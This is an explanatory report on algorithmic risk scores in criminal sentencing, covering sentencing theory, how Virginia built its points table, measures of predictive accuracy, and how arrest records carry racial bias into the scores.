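# Algorithmic risk scores in criminal sentencing: fairness, transparency and the role of the judge

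## Sentencing and the place of risk scores in it

An algorithmic risk score is a computed estimate of how likely a person is to commit another crime, given as a number or a category (low, medium or high). The risk assessment tool that produces it may be a questionnaire, a points table or a statistical model. Parole boards and prisons have used such estimates for decades, and in many American states a judge may now see one before passing sentence. These tools predict reoffending, which agencies can only count from official records, as a new arrest, conviction or imprisonment within a set period. Definitions differ even within one state. For theft and drug crimes, Virginia counts an arrest within three years of release from prison that leads to a felony conviction, according to *The Use of Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Hyatt and Chanenson, 2016). For sex offenders, a new arrest for a sex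 crime or any other crime against a person is enough.

### What the judge decides, and what the sentence is for

After a conviction, the judge chooses a punishment within limits the legislature has set. Hyatt and Chanenson distinguish three choices that a score might inform: whether the person goes to prison at all (the "in/out" decision), how long the sentence lasts, and which conditions apply to a sentence in the community. A tool can suit one of these choices but not the others. Arizona tells its judges to use its tool only for setting conditions, because it has passed validation only for that use. Validation checks a tool's predictions against what happened to people whose data was not used to build it.

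Lawyers usually give four purposes for a sentence. Desert means punishing the offender in proportion to his blame for the crime. Deterrence means discouraging him or others from offending. Incapacitation means holding him where he cannot commit crimes, and rehabilitation means trying to change him so that he stops offending.

Punishing offenders according to desert requires no prediction, since blame for a burglary does not depend on what the burglar does five years later. Deterring other people requires a forecast of how would-be offenders respond to penalties, which one defendant's risk score does not provide. Incapacitation requires a prediction about the defendant, because locking up someone who would not have offended again prevents no crime. Rehabilitation does too, if one accepts the "risk principle" that the Congressional Research Service (2015) describes, under which low-risk people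 should get little or no intervention and programmes should concentrate on the rest.

A strict retributivist has no use for a risk score. The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch described confinement on a forecast as "rather foreign to our traditions of justice", in which the state takes a person's liberty for a proven past offence. The usual reply is that judges predict anyway. Morris and Miller (1987), writing for the research arm of the US Justice Department, pointed out that every member of the Supreme Court then accepted that sentencing involves predicting future conduct. They argued that it would be unethical to keep relying on unaided guesses, because these are wrong more often than statistical forecasts. That argument looks weaker now, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed later comparisons of human and algorithmic prediction in *Man and Machine* and found mixed results.

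### Limiting retributivism

Norval Morris, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposed the best-known compromise, which he called limiting retributivism. He argued that people can seldom say exactly which punishment a crime deserves, but readily recognise some punishments as unjust. Desert therefore usually sets a range of "not undeserved" punishments, within which the judge may consider other things, including the risk of reoffending. If a certain burglary deserves at most three years, a judge might raise the sentence from two years to three because of a high risk score, but could never raise it to four.

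Morris and Miller proposed three principles for using predictions of dangerousness in sentencing. First, a prediction must not increase punishment beyond what the person would deserve without it. Second, predictions may influence the sentence within that limit. Third, a judge may treat someone more severely as dangerous only if reliable evidence shows that people like him become violent at a substantially higher rate than others with closely similar records and crimes. They conceded that few uses of prediction could meet the third principle at the time because studies were lacking.

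Sources differ on whether what an offender deserves sets a lower limit on the sentence as well as an upper one. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature*, describes it as an upper limit only, while *Predictions of Dangerousness* (Miller and Morris, 1987) describes both limits. The difference matters most to low-risk defendants, because without a lower limit a low risk score could keep them out of prison altogether.

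The obvious objection to using predictions of violence in sentencing is that they are often wrong. Morris and Miller assumed that the best long-term predictions were right about one time in three, so two of every three people held longer as dangerous would have harmed nobody. They replied that the presumption of innocence ends with conviction. All three people already deserve some sentence in the range, and the forecast only settles where in the range it falls. This defence depends on a firm upper limit to the deserved sentence. *Preventing Undeserved Punishment*, a law review article, argues that most sentencing regimes lack one. They have judges weigh desert and social benefit together, which tempts judges to exaggerate what an offender deserves when a longer sentence looks useful. The article proposes requiring judges to fix the maximum deserved sentence before they consider the future.

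Even so, Frase (2003), in *Limiting Retributivism*, found some version of Morris's approach in the sentencing law of almost every American state. The American Law Institute, a private body that drafts model statutes, built on that approach in the 2017 revision of its Model Penal Code. Under the Code, states should develop tools to identify people who pose an unusually low risk, and judges may give those people a shorter prison term or none. The commentary expresses caution about using high scores to lengthen sentences. The legal scholar Christopher Lewis argues that sentencing by risk is unjust even if limiting retributivism is correct, the scores are reliable and courts use them only to reduce sentences. On any view, one drawback is that two people equally to blame for the same crime can receive different sentences.

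### From conviction to hearing

Dale Whitcomb, an invented defendant aged 24, pleads guilty to burglary in a state that includes risk scores in presentence reports. A judge reads a presentence report before sentencing a convicted person, and it is often the judge's main source on both the person and the crime. For *Supervising Sentencing*, O'Leary (2024) collected almost 200 internal policy documents from the agencies that produce these reports. In every state except Delaware, community supervision officers write them, and these officers work for the same agencies that supervise people on probation and parole.

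An officer interviews Whitcomb from a standard questionnaire. Some of the forms O'Leary obtained include questions about suicide attempts, childhood abuse, the reason for a divorce, or job satisfaction. The officer then goes through police records and seeks the release of Whitcomb's medical and school files. Some of this information can be counted, such as earlier convictions, but some is the officer's opinion. Agencies ask officers, as a matter of policy, to judge a defendant's "attitude" to the crime, or whether he has a "positive support system".

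The officer enters the items the tool requires, and the tool returns "high risk". The officer copies this into the report, which goes to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence before the hearing. At the hearing, the prosecutor can point to the score, and the defence lawyer can point to Whitcomb's steady job. *Assessing Risk* notes that states have made these tools advisory, so the judge may give the score much weight or none when deciding the sentence. After sentencing, the report can also affect Whitcomb's classification in prison, his chance of parole and sometimes his sentence in a later case.

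Courts describe the officer in this process as a neutral gatherer of information. O'Leary disagrees, arguing that the choice of questions and the reading of the answers already favour a punitive view of the purpose of sentencing.

Other states would handle Whitcomb's score differently. Virginia needs no interview, because its tool uses only data the courts already hold. Hyatt and Chanenson found that in some places the officer knows the score but leaves it out of the report, so it may influence the officer's recommendation without the judge seeing it. Elsewhere the judge imposes probation first, and the probation department then uses the score to decide how closely to supervise. They also describe "off-label" use, a term borrowed from medicine. One large suburban county's presentence reports included, with no real explanation, scores from a tool designed for people already in the correctional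 system. At least one judge there appears to have remarked on a high score during a sentencing hearing.

### From parole tables to sentencing tools

Miller and Morris trace prediction in criminal law to the vagrancy acts of Elizabethan England, which punished people for what they seemed likely to do. Statistical prediction began with parole, the release of prisoners before their full term. Hyatt and Chanenson estimate that by 2016 actuarial forecasts had played a part in parole decisions for more than 85 years, which dates the first tables to around 1930. A table that works for a parole board may not work in court, because parole boards consider only people already in prison, while judges also sentence people who may never go there.

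For much of the twentieth century, sentencing combined prediction with rehabilitation. The state was to treat the offenders it could cure and isolate the bad risks. By the early 1980s this approach had lost much of its appeal. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson (1983) give two reasons: forecasts wrongly marked too many people as future offenders, and critics doubted that it was ethical to punish people for choices they were expected to make. Desert became the leading idea. In *Risk Redux*, Monahan and Skeem (2013) described a "remarkable resurgence" of risk assessment in the preceding few years, after almost four decades of "just deserts".

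Specialists divide risk assessment methods into four generations. The first is the unaided judgment of a professional. The second uses fixed facts such as criminal history and age at first offence. The third adds circumstances that can change, such as addiction or employment, and the fourth ties the assessment to a plan for managing the person. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a third-generation tool that appeared in the 1990s, is among the most widely used in the world. The company Northpointe (now Equivant) created COMPAS, a commercial fourth-generation tool, in 1998. Most risk assessment tools came out of correctional work, and their makers tested them on people already serving sentences.

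Virginia designed a risk score for use in sentencing. When the state abolished parole in 1994, its legislature feared that longer terms for violent offenders would overwhelm the prisons, so it told a new sentencing commission to identify the 25 percent of prison-bound drug and property offenders who posed the least risk. The resulting points table was adopted statewide in 2002 and was the first in the country to form part of a state's sentencing guidelines.

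It is hard to say how far such scores have spread since. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, a critical law review article from 2014, reported that courts in at least twenty states used them and noted a similar trend in Canada and the United Kingdom. Two years later, Hyatt and Chanenson found that only a few states had a uniform statewide policy and that an unknown number of local courts and individual judges used scores on their own initiative. Some states have passed laws on their use. A Tennessee law, quoted in the National Center for State Courts' *Using Offender Risk and Needs Assessment Information at Sentencing* (2011), requires presentence reports to include results from a validated tool. In *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) call risk tools the most mature and widely deployed class of algorithm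 across all stages of the justice system, but say that comprehensive figures on adoption are lacking.

Whether to call these tools artificial intelligence is partly a matter of labelling. Most are regressions, which add up weighted facts about a person, or points tables derived from regressions. Equivant publishes little about COMPAS, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is also an additive formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one complex machine-learning system in real use, a "random forest", which combines many decision trees. Pennsylvania's parole board used it, not the state's sentencing judges. One reason such systems are rare may be that they do best on rich data such as images or text, while a criminal risk tool typically works from a short list of facts like age and criminal history.

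### The terms, with 1,000 invented people

Suppose the state uses the tool that rated Whitcomb "high" to score 1,000 other people, and follows each of them for three years after release. Half belong to group A and half to group B. The groups could be two races, age bands or counties. According to the tool's manual, "high" means a 60% chance of reoffending and "low" means a 20% chance.

| | High risk, reoffended | High risk, did not | Low risk, reoffended | Low risk, did not | Total |
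|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 225 | 150 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| Group B | 75 | 50 | 75 | 300 | 500 |
| Everyone | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that reoffends within the period. Here it is 400 in 1,000, or 40%, with 50% in group A and 30% in group B. (Morris and his contemporaries called it the "base expectancy rate", and Morris thought it "quite desirable" that judges should know it.)

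The *false positive rate* is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had labelled high risk. Of the 600 people who did not reoffend, it had labelled 200 high risk, so the rate is 33%. This rate is easily confused with the share of high-risk labels that proved wrong, which is 200 out of 500, or 40%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people who did reoffend whom the tool had labelled low risk. Here it is 100 out of 400, or 25%. Both rates depend on where the state draws the line between low and high risk. With a lower line, the tool misses fewer reoffenders but wrongly flags more people who do not reoffend, and statistics cannot determine which error is worse.

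*Predictive parity* holds when people labelled high risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. It holds here because 60% of those labelled high risk reoffended in both group A (225 of 375) and group B (75 of 125). *Calibration* means that predicted rates match observed rates. The manual's predicted rates of 60% and 20% match those in the table, both overall and in each group. Whitcomb's "high" label therefore means that he resembles people of whom three in five reoffended, but the judge cannot tell from it whether he will reoffend.

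The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table allows 400 × 600 = 240,000 such pairs. The reoffender has the higher label in 120,000 of them and the lower label in 20,000. The labels tie in the other 100,000, and each tie counts as half. That gives 170,000 out of 240,000, or about 0.71. Researchers prefer the AUC to the share of correct predictions because, where only 5% of people reoffend, a tool that labelled everyone low risk would be right 95% of the time but useless. The AUC measures only ranking, so it would still be 0.71 if the manual had given rates of 80% and 40%, even though the tool would no longer be calibrated.

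Whitcomb's "high" risk score raises four questions for the court. Does the tool treat people unequally according to the group they belong to? Are its predictions still accurate years after its developers collected their data? How much are Whitcomb and his lawyer allowed to learn about how it works? If the judge relies on the score and the sentence is wrong, who is responsible?

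## How a risk score is built and how accurately it predicts

Developers build a risk score like Whitcomb's from other people's old case records. They find out who reoffended and work out which recorded facts distinguish those people from the rest. Virginia's nonviolent risk assessment is the easiest example to follow, because the state publishes it and outside researchers documented how the sentencing commission made it. Whitcomb would not get a score in Virginia, because the commission found that burglars in its data were among those more likely to reoffend and excluded anyone with a past or present burglary conviction.

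### From old case files to a points table

Developers first choose a group of past offenders to study. *Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues, 2002) describes the sample used for the pilot version, which the commission designed in 1996. The sample was 2,013 people convicted of fraud, larceny or drug crimes who left jail or prison between July 1991 and December 1992. Staff drew equal numbers for each type of crime and oversampled people with juvenile records, so that they had enough of each to study. They then weighted the cases back to their real proportions. Most of the data came from presentence reports. The average age was 29, 78% were men, and 54% had no job at the time of the crime. Because the sample was already a few years old, staff compared it with people convicted in 1995 and concluded that the two groups were much alike.

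The next step is to choose an outcome and a follow-up period. The commission counted new felony convictions and searched records up to the end of 1995, so it followed everyone for at least three years. The measured rate of reoffending depends heavily on the outcome chosen. Of 962 people who left Virginia's prisons in 1993, police rearrested 49.3% within three years, but only 22.4% received a new felony conviction. Arrests give statisticians more cases to work with, but they also partly reflect where police look for crime.

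The commission then fitted weights by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a new felony conviction. Each x is a recorded fact, such as 1 for "unemployed" and 0 for "employed", and each b is the weight on that fact. The computer picks the weights that best fit what happened to the people in the sample. Because it fits all the weights together, each one measures what a fact adds once the others are known. If unemployed people reoffended more only because they were younger, the weight on unemployment would shrink towards zero.

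The pilot version used eleven factors. Four describe the person: sex, age, marital status and employment. Two concern the current crime: whether the offender acted alone and whether there were additional offences. Four come from the adult record: arrest or confinement in the past 12 months, prior criminal record, prior drug felonies and earlier incarceration. The last is incarceration as a juvenile. Race also predicted reconviction, but the commission left it out, reasoning that it was a proxy for conditions such as poverty and poor schools. Staff adjusted the model so that the weights on the eleven factors would not reflect the effect of race.

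Officers fill in the tool by hand, so the weights must be converted to whole numbers. Virginia's staff derived the points with a related technique called discriminant analysis, but invented figures can show the principle. Suppose the regression gives a starting value (b₀) of −2.2 and these weights: 0.88 for being under 25, 0.61 for earlier imprisonment, 0.47 for a recent arrest and 0.33 for having no job. Dividing each weight by 0.3 and rounding gives 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. An unemployed man of 22 with a recent arrest scores 6, and his risk under the full equation is 37%. If he had been to prison before but had no recent arrest, he would also score 6, but his calculated risk would be 41%. Rounding loses a little information but makes the tool much easier to use and check.

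The commission has rebuilt the tool twice since the pilot. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the version that went statewide in July 2002, which was based on a new random sample of 1,500 people, some of whom had received sentences without incarceration. It dropped three factors (acting alone, prior drug felonies and juvenile incarceration) and added the type of crime. A revision in 2013 removed socioeconomic factors such as employment. The revision also split the tool into one version for drug crimes and another for larceny and fraud, because separate versions predicted better, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The larceny version described in *Assessing Risk* has only five factors: age, sex, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the person was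 under legal restraint, such as probation, at the time of the crime.

In court, a probation officer or prosecutor completes a series of worksheets, the last of which is the risk tool. The earlier worksheets produce the ordinary guidelines recommendation, and they score the person's risk only if that recommendation is jail or prison. People are ineligible if they have a current or past violent felony conviction, sold an ounce or more of cocaine, or face a mandatory minimum term. If the score is low enough, the officer or prosecutor ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. For someone facing prison, the alternative may be probation or a shorter term in a local jail. For someone facing jail, it is a sentence without incarceration. The judge may follow either recommendation and still comply with the guidelines.

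Errors can enter at this point too. Probation officers told Ostrom and colleagues that they worried most about scoring the prior record accurately, and that juvenile records were very hard to verify without a presentence report. Officers completed these reports in more than 70% of cases in the pilot courts, but the statewide average was 54%.

### Where to draw the line

In the pilot, the tool recommended diversion for anyone with nine points or fewer. The commission chose this cutoff to meet the legislature's 25% target, which the Virginia Code (2014) tells it to pursue "with due regard for public safety needs". Courts were already giving more than a quarter of property and drug offenders sentences without incarceration, so the commission read the target as a quarter of those who would otherwise go to jail or prison.

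So "low risk" in Virginia originally meant roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of this group, whatever their actual chance of reoffending. The commission widened the label in July 2004 by raising the cutoff three points. By fiscal year 2016, 46% of the people scored were labeled low risk, according to *Assessing Risk*. In fiscal 2025, the tool recommended an alternative for 49% of 4,225 people.

Changing the cutoff score reduces one kind of error but increases another. The table below uses 1,000 hypothetical people, 300 of whom would reoffend if free, to show what happens if a state diverts everyone at or below a given score.

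| Highest score diverted | People diverted | Diverted people who reoffend | People locked up who would not have reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 520 |
| 9 | 450 | 70 | 320 |
| 14 | 750 | 175 | 125 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 9 spares 200 people a needless term of incarceration but leaves 50 more reoffenders in the community, or four people spared for each extra reoffender. Raising it from 9 to 14 spares another 195 people but adds 105 reoffenders, or about 1.9 spared for each. A state that stops at 9 therefore treats one extra reoffender as worse than about 1.9 needless terms of incarceration, but no worse than four. The regression cannot determine that ratio, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and ask whether violent crimes should have a lower one. A quota like Virginia's also implies a ratio, without anyone having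 to state or defend it.

### How accurate the tools are

Researchers usually report accuracy as an AUC. *The Predictive Performance of Criminal Risk Assessment Tools Used at Sentencing* (Fazel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed validation studies of sentencing tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs in the review ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. The second range is the better guide because small samples are more likely to produce extreme results by chance. Fazel and colleagues also warned that studies tended to overestimate a tool's performance when its developers were among the authors.

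Tools used before trial do about as well. Desmarais and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, covered six of them and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. These results apply only loosely to sentencing, because a pretrial tool covers the period until the case ends and often predicts a missed court date, while a sentencing tool may have to forecast crime years after the hearing. An older meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues (2012) pooled 68 studies from thirteen countries and found average AUCs of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. An AUC of 0.66 means that a tool ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender about two times in three.

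Very few of these studies report calibration, so a judge who reads "60%" in a report often has no evidence that the figure is right. This problem hardly arises in Virginia, where the judge gets a ticked box and, further back in the papers, a points total with no reoffending rate.

Stevenson and Doleac used another measure of accuracy, R², to assess the 2002 version of Virginia's risk score. R² is the share of the variation in reoffending that the score explains, from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one. Among people sentenced without incarceration in fiscal 2003 and 2004, the score explained under 2% of the variation. Stevenson and Doleac then built their own model, with more criminal history data and a more flexible method. It explained under 3% of the variation in the data they trained it on and under 2% in the later cases.

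Those figures sound damning, yet both scores sorted people usefully. The tenth of people with the highest scores reoffended at a rate about 14 percentage points above that of the tenth with the lowest. A simple case shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose half of a population has a 10% chance of reoffending and the other half a 20% chance, so that the overall rate is 15%. For a yes-or-no outcome, R² is the variance of the group rates divided by the total variance:

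R² = 0.05² / (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.0025 / 0.1275 ≈ 0.02

Suppose a score divides offenders into two equal halves, with 10% of the lower-risk half and 20% of the higher-risk half reoffending. The score would explain only 2% of the variation in reoffending, and its AUC would be about 0.60. But a state that diverted 1,000 people from prison could expect 100 of them to reoffend if it chose them from the lower-risk half, and 200 if it chose them from the higher-risk half, which is a large difference for a legislature managing prison numbers. A judge sentencing one person from the higher-risk half learns only that that person's chance of reoffending is 20% rather than the average 15%, and four out of five people in that half will not reoffend.

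*Assessing Risk* gives the commission's own figures for the later, revised tools, and these look better. Among drug offenders, 12% of the low-risk group had a new felony conviction within three years of release, against 44% of the higher-risk group. For property offenders, the rates were 19% and 38%. If the two groups of drug offenders were equal in size, the difference in their rates would correspond to an R² of about 13%, several times what Stevenson and Doleac found. The two studies are hard to compare because they tested different versions of the tool on different people and measured reoffending from different starting points. Even in the commission's figures, more than half of the higher-risk drug offenders had no new felony conviction in the three years.

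### The outcomes nobody sees

Someone in prison has little chance to commit a burglary in town, so the records cannot show whether he would have committed one if free. Past decisions therefore determine whose outcomes become known, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Developers can leave prisoners out of the data or measure their outcomes after release, but by then they are older, and prison may have changed their work, friends and habits. Either way, the records do not show what they would have done if the judge had released them at sentencing.

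Virginia's tool is especially prone to this problem. It is meant to identify low-risk people among those bound for jail or prison, but it is easiest to test on people whom judges did not lock up. Stevenson and Doleac feared that it might be good at identifying the riskiest people among those already free but poor at identifying low-risk people among those facing incarceration.

To estimate how likely people would be to face new felony charges if they were free, the researchers used a cutoff in the sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommend prison for people whose separate score, from an earlier worksheet, is above that cutoff. People just above and just below it are nearly alike, but those just above it spend about a third more of the following year behind bars. If they also pick up fewer new felony charges that year, the difference shows how many charges incarceration prevented, and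 so how likely people near the cutoff were to be charged if free.

Stevenson and Doleac repeated the calculation for each third of the risk scores. The estimated chance of a new felony charge within a year was 14% in the lowest third, 23% in the middle and 27% in the highest. The tool can therefore rank people who are borderline cases for prison. The method cannot test it on people whom almost every judge would imprison. They expect the R² would fall further if everyone could be included.

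### People against formulas

Ostrom and colleagues argue that a risk tool should be judged by whether it improves on decisions made without it, so even a tool that is not very accurate can be worth having. In 2002 they thought it fairly clear that such tools were an improvement. Most studies since the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) had found that formulas predicted more accurately than professionals, including mental health professionals and prison caseworkers.

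*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) casts doubt on whether the commercial tool COMPAS predicts reoffending better than people without expertise. The study used 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored before trial. Online participants read a short description of each defendant's sex, age, criminal history and current charge, then predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, compared with 67% for the participants' majority vote. A formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

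Unlike a judge, the volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could adjust as they went along. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got nearly the same result. But in three other datasets the algorithms predicted more accurately than the participants, and the gap was especially wide when participants got no feedback. The algorithms were also more accurate when both they and the participants received a longer list of risk factors.

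The reply is closer to court practice on both points, because a judge may wait years to learn what became of someone, if they ever do, and a presentence report holds far more than a few facts. But both experiments tested lay people reading summaries on a screen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge also sees things that no tool records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Some of these help prediction, but others, such as a defendant's demeanour, may only add noise, as may the judge's own fatigue. Written summaries leave out both the helpful information and the noise, so an experiment that uses them cannot show which has the larger effect.

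Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions by New York City judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, to predict who would fail to appear in court. To limit the selective labels problem, they used the fact that some judges release many more people than others, even though cases are assigned to judges largely by chance. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the model choose whom to detain until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge. They knew the outcome for everyone in the starting group, so they could compare the model's results with the stricter judge's.

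Stevenson and Doleac cite the study's best-known estimate, that a bail algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without adding to the jail population. In the New York analysis, "crime" meant missing court. The estimate comes from a simulation, which requires a stronger assumption than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. The simulation releases some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate outcomes that nobody observed.

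Such comparisons also have a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoffs. The comparisons rest on the assumption that the judge is trying only to prevent one bad outcome, so every departure from that aim counts as a mistake. That assumption is close to right for New York's bail law, which told judges to consider only the risk of flight, but it suits sentencing badly because a judge also weighs what the offender deserves and other purposes of punishment.

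Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending and weighs heavily in almost every tool. But courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency, because they see young people as more impulsive and less to blame, and expect many to grow out of crime. A judge who is lenient toward a 19-year-old with a high score may still agree with the forecast. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants, and concluded that earlier research had probably overstated how often judges mispredict. If so, better forecasts would improve sentencing less than the bail simulations suggest.

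### Whether complex models do better

A points table can miss patterns that a random forest can detect, such as a prior arrest mattering more at age 20 than at 45. Stevenson and Doleac therefore used a random forest to build their alternative to Virginia's score. Among defendants near the threshold for a prison sentence, the gap in reoffending between the highest-risk and lowest-risk thirds was 14 percentage points with their model and 13 with the state's table. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

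Bail research supports the same conclusion. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung and colleagues (2017) predicted missed court dates from age and earlier missed dates nearly as well as a random forest did from 64 facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence across the wider literature mixed. For the short lists of facts that sentencing tools now use, there is no good evidence that a court loses much accuracy by choosing a table that a defendant can check by hand.

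### One person, several defensible scores

If many designs predict about equally well, accuracy figures cannot settle which one to use. Developers repeatedly have to choose among reasonable options, such as which outcome to count, how long to follow people or where to set the cutoff. Equally justifiable choices can give the same defendant different scores, which *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) calls predictive inconsistency.

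Changes to Virginia's rules could alter a defendant's score or recommendation even if the defendant's record and chance of reoffending stayed the same. Someone two points above the cutoff on 30 June 2004 got no recommendation for diversion, but would have got one the next day. Acting alone counted in a thief's score in the pilot courts, but not after the statewide launch. Employment status counted until 2013.

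Greene and colleagues expect this inconsistency to persist because people in a plural society will keep disagreeing about the choices behind it. They propose that developers document the reasonable alternatives, rerun the tool under each, and report how much an individual's score changes. For Whitcomb, developers might build the tool in fifty defensible ways. If 48 versions rated him "high", the judge could treat the label as a fairly stable reading of his record, but if only 26 did, the label would depend about as much on the developers' choices as on anything he had done.

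## How bias enters through criminal records and personal data

Developers now largely agree on leaving race out of their tools. Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, recounts that the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who pioneered statistical parole prediction in 1928, paid close attention to race and national origin. A California score still used race as one of four factors in the 1970s. Today, leaving race out can serve as evidence of fairness. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), evaluators have called many tools objective because any two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record get the same prediction.

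A tool can pass that test and still treat groups unequally. The records it learns to predict may reflect policing as well as crime, its inputs may stand in for race or poverty, and weights that work for most people may predict poorly for a smaller group.

### When arrests stand in for crimes

Two hypothetical districts, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 convicted people, half of whom had also committed an earlier crime. After release, 60% of that half and 20% of the other half commit a new crime, so 400 people reoffend in each district. But police patrol Northside heavily and arrest 60% of the people who commit a crime there, compared with 20% in Southside.

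| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Committed a new crime | 400 | 400 |
| Rearrested for it | 240 | 80 |
| Had an earlier arrest | 300 | 100 |

Developers now build a tool with a single input, whether the person had an earlier arrest. Across both districts, police rearrest 30% of the people who had one and 12.5% of those who did not, so the tool uses these rates as its two risk scores. It doesn't use race or address, yet three times as many Northside people as Southside people get the higher score. If most of Northside is Black and most of Southside is white, risk scores will differ by race even though crime rates do not.

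A validation study would not reveal the problem, because it would use arrests too. Among people with the 30% score, 60% commit a new crime in each district, but police rearrest 36% in Northside and 12% in Southside. An auditor who relied on the rearrest figures would conclude that the tool was too lenient towards Northside and might raise scores there. Counting convictions instead, as Virginia does, excludes arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but it still misses people the police never caught.

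Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate how much such audits miss. They calculated four scores for each of 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, using three American pretrial tools and one British reconviction scale. Black people's scores were higher than those of white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

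They then estimated the crimes that had never led to an arrest. Dividing a group's arrests by its chance of arrest per crime gives its total crimes, so 10 arrests at a rate of one per 50 crimes means 500 crimes. The arrest rates came from national surveys in which people reported their own drug use and drink-driving, or crimes that others had committed against them. The researchers distributed the estimated crimes among the people in the sample and matched those people again, on crimes instead of arrests. The gap between Black and white people grew to between 4.5% and 11% of the range.

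These larger figures are partly simulated because nobody knows who committed the undetected crimes, and the national arrest rates used may not fit one Texas county. The gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, but they found no similar increase for Hispanic people, for whom the data were poorer. Sentencing tools also rely on past records, so they have the same weakness, though the gap may not be the same size.

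### Whether violent arrests are more reliable

Many researchers prefer to test tools against arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over arrests for stabbings than for drug possession, and the racial mix of violent offenders whom victims describe roughly matches the mix of people arrested. The Harris County results give this view some support. One of the pretrial tools has separate scores for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest. With undetected crimes included, the racial gap was 7.1% of the range for the any-arrest score and 4.7% for the violent-arrest score.

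*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this view using police reports of violent crimes in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. The study included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and counted how many led to an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
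| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For assault and robbery, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, mainly because of where the crimes took place. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may help them less, but their data cannot show whether either explanation is right.

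A tool built on violent arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate the risk posed by people in Memphis, most of them Black. For drug crimes, the distortion tends to run the other way, because police find many of them through their own patrols. A tool might also rate sex offenders too low, since few rapes lead to an arrest. All these figures leave out crimes the police never heard about, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Switching to violent arrests may make the scores overstate Black defendants' risk less, but the scores will still depend on where people live and which crimes they tend to commit.

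Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates or breaches of parole conditions. Courts know directly who missed a court date, but sentencing judges want to know about future crime. Breaches of parole also depend on how closely an officer watches the person on parole. Warren and colleagues list supervision violations, arrests and charges among the data that tend to reproduce racial and economic disparities.

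### What the inputs stand for

Uneven policing also distorts criminal history, which almost every tool uses as an input. In the Northside example, this distortion produced the whole gap in scores. Age can make the problem worse, because older people have had more time to accumulate arrests. In Harris County, counting undetected crime generally widened the racial gap more for people over 30 than for younger adults. A question about age at first arrest measures when the police first caught someone, which may be years after the first offence.

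Facts about a person's life can also carry bias. Laufer points out that employment, housing and psychiatric labels depend on decisions by employers, landlords and doctors. If landlords turn away Black applicants, a tool that adds points for unstable housing counts the effect of that discrimination as a sign of danger. COMPAS has a section on arrests and convictions in the defendant's family, so heavy policing of relatives can raise the defendant's score.

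Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) reviewed 56 American studies in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, and 79% of them concluded that AI and machine learning can or do contribute to bias in risk assessment. The most often cited sources of bias were historical court records and inputs closely tied to race, sex or age. The 79% is a share of papers, many of which reanalysed the same COMPAS data from Broward County, so it cannot show how common biased tools are.

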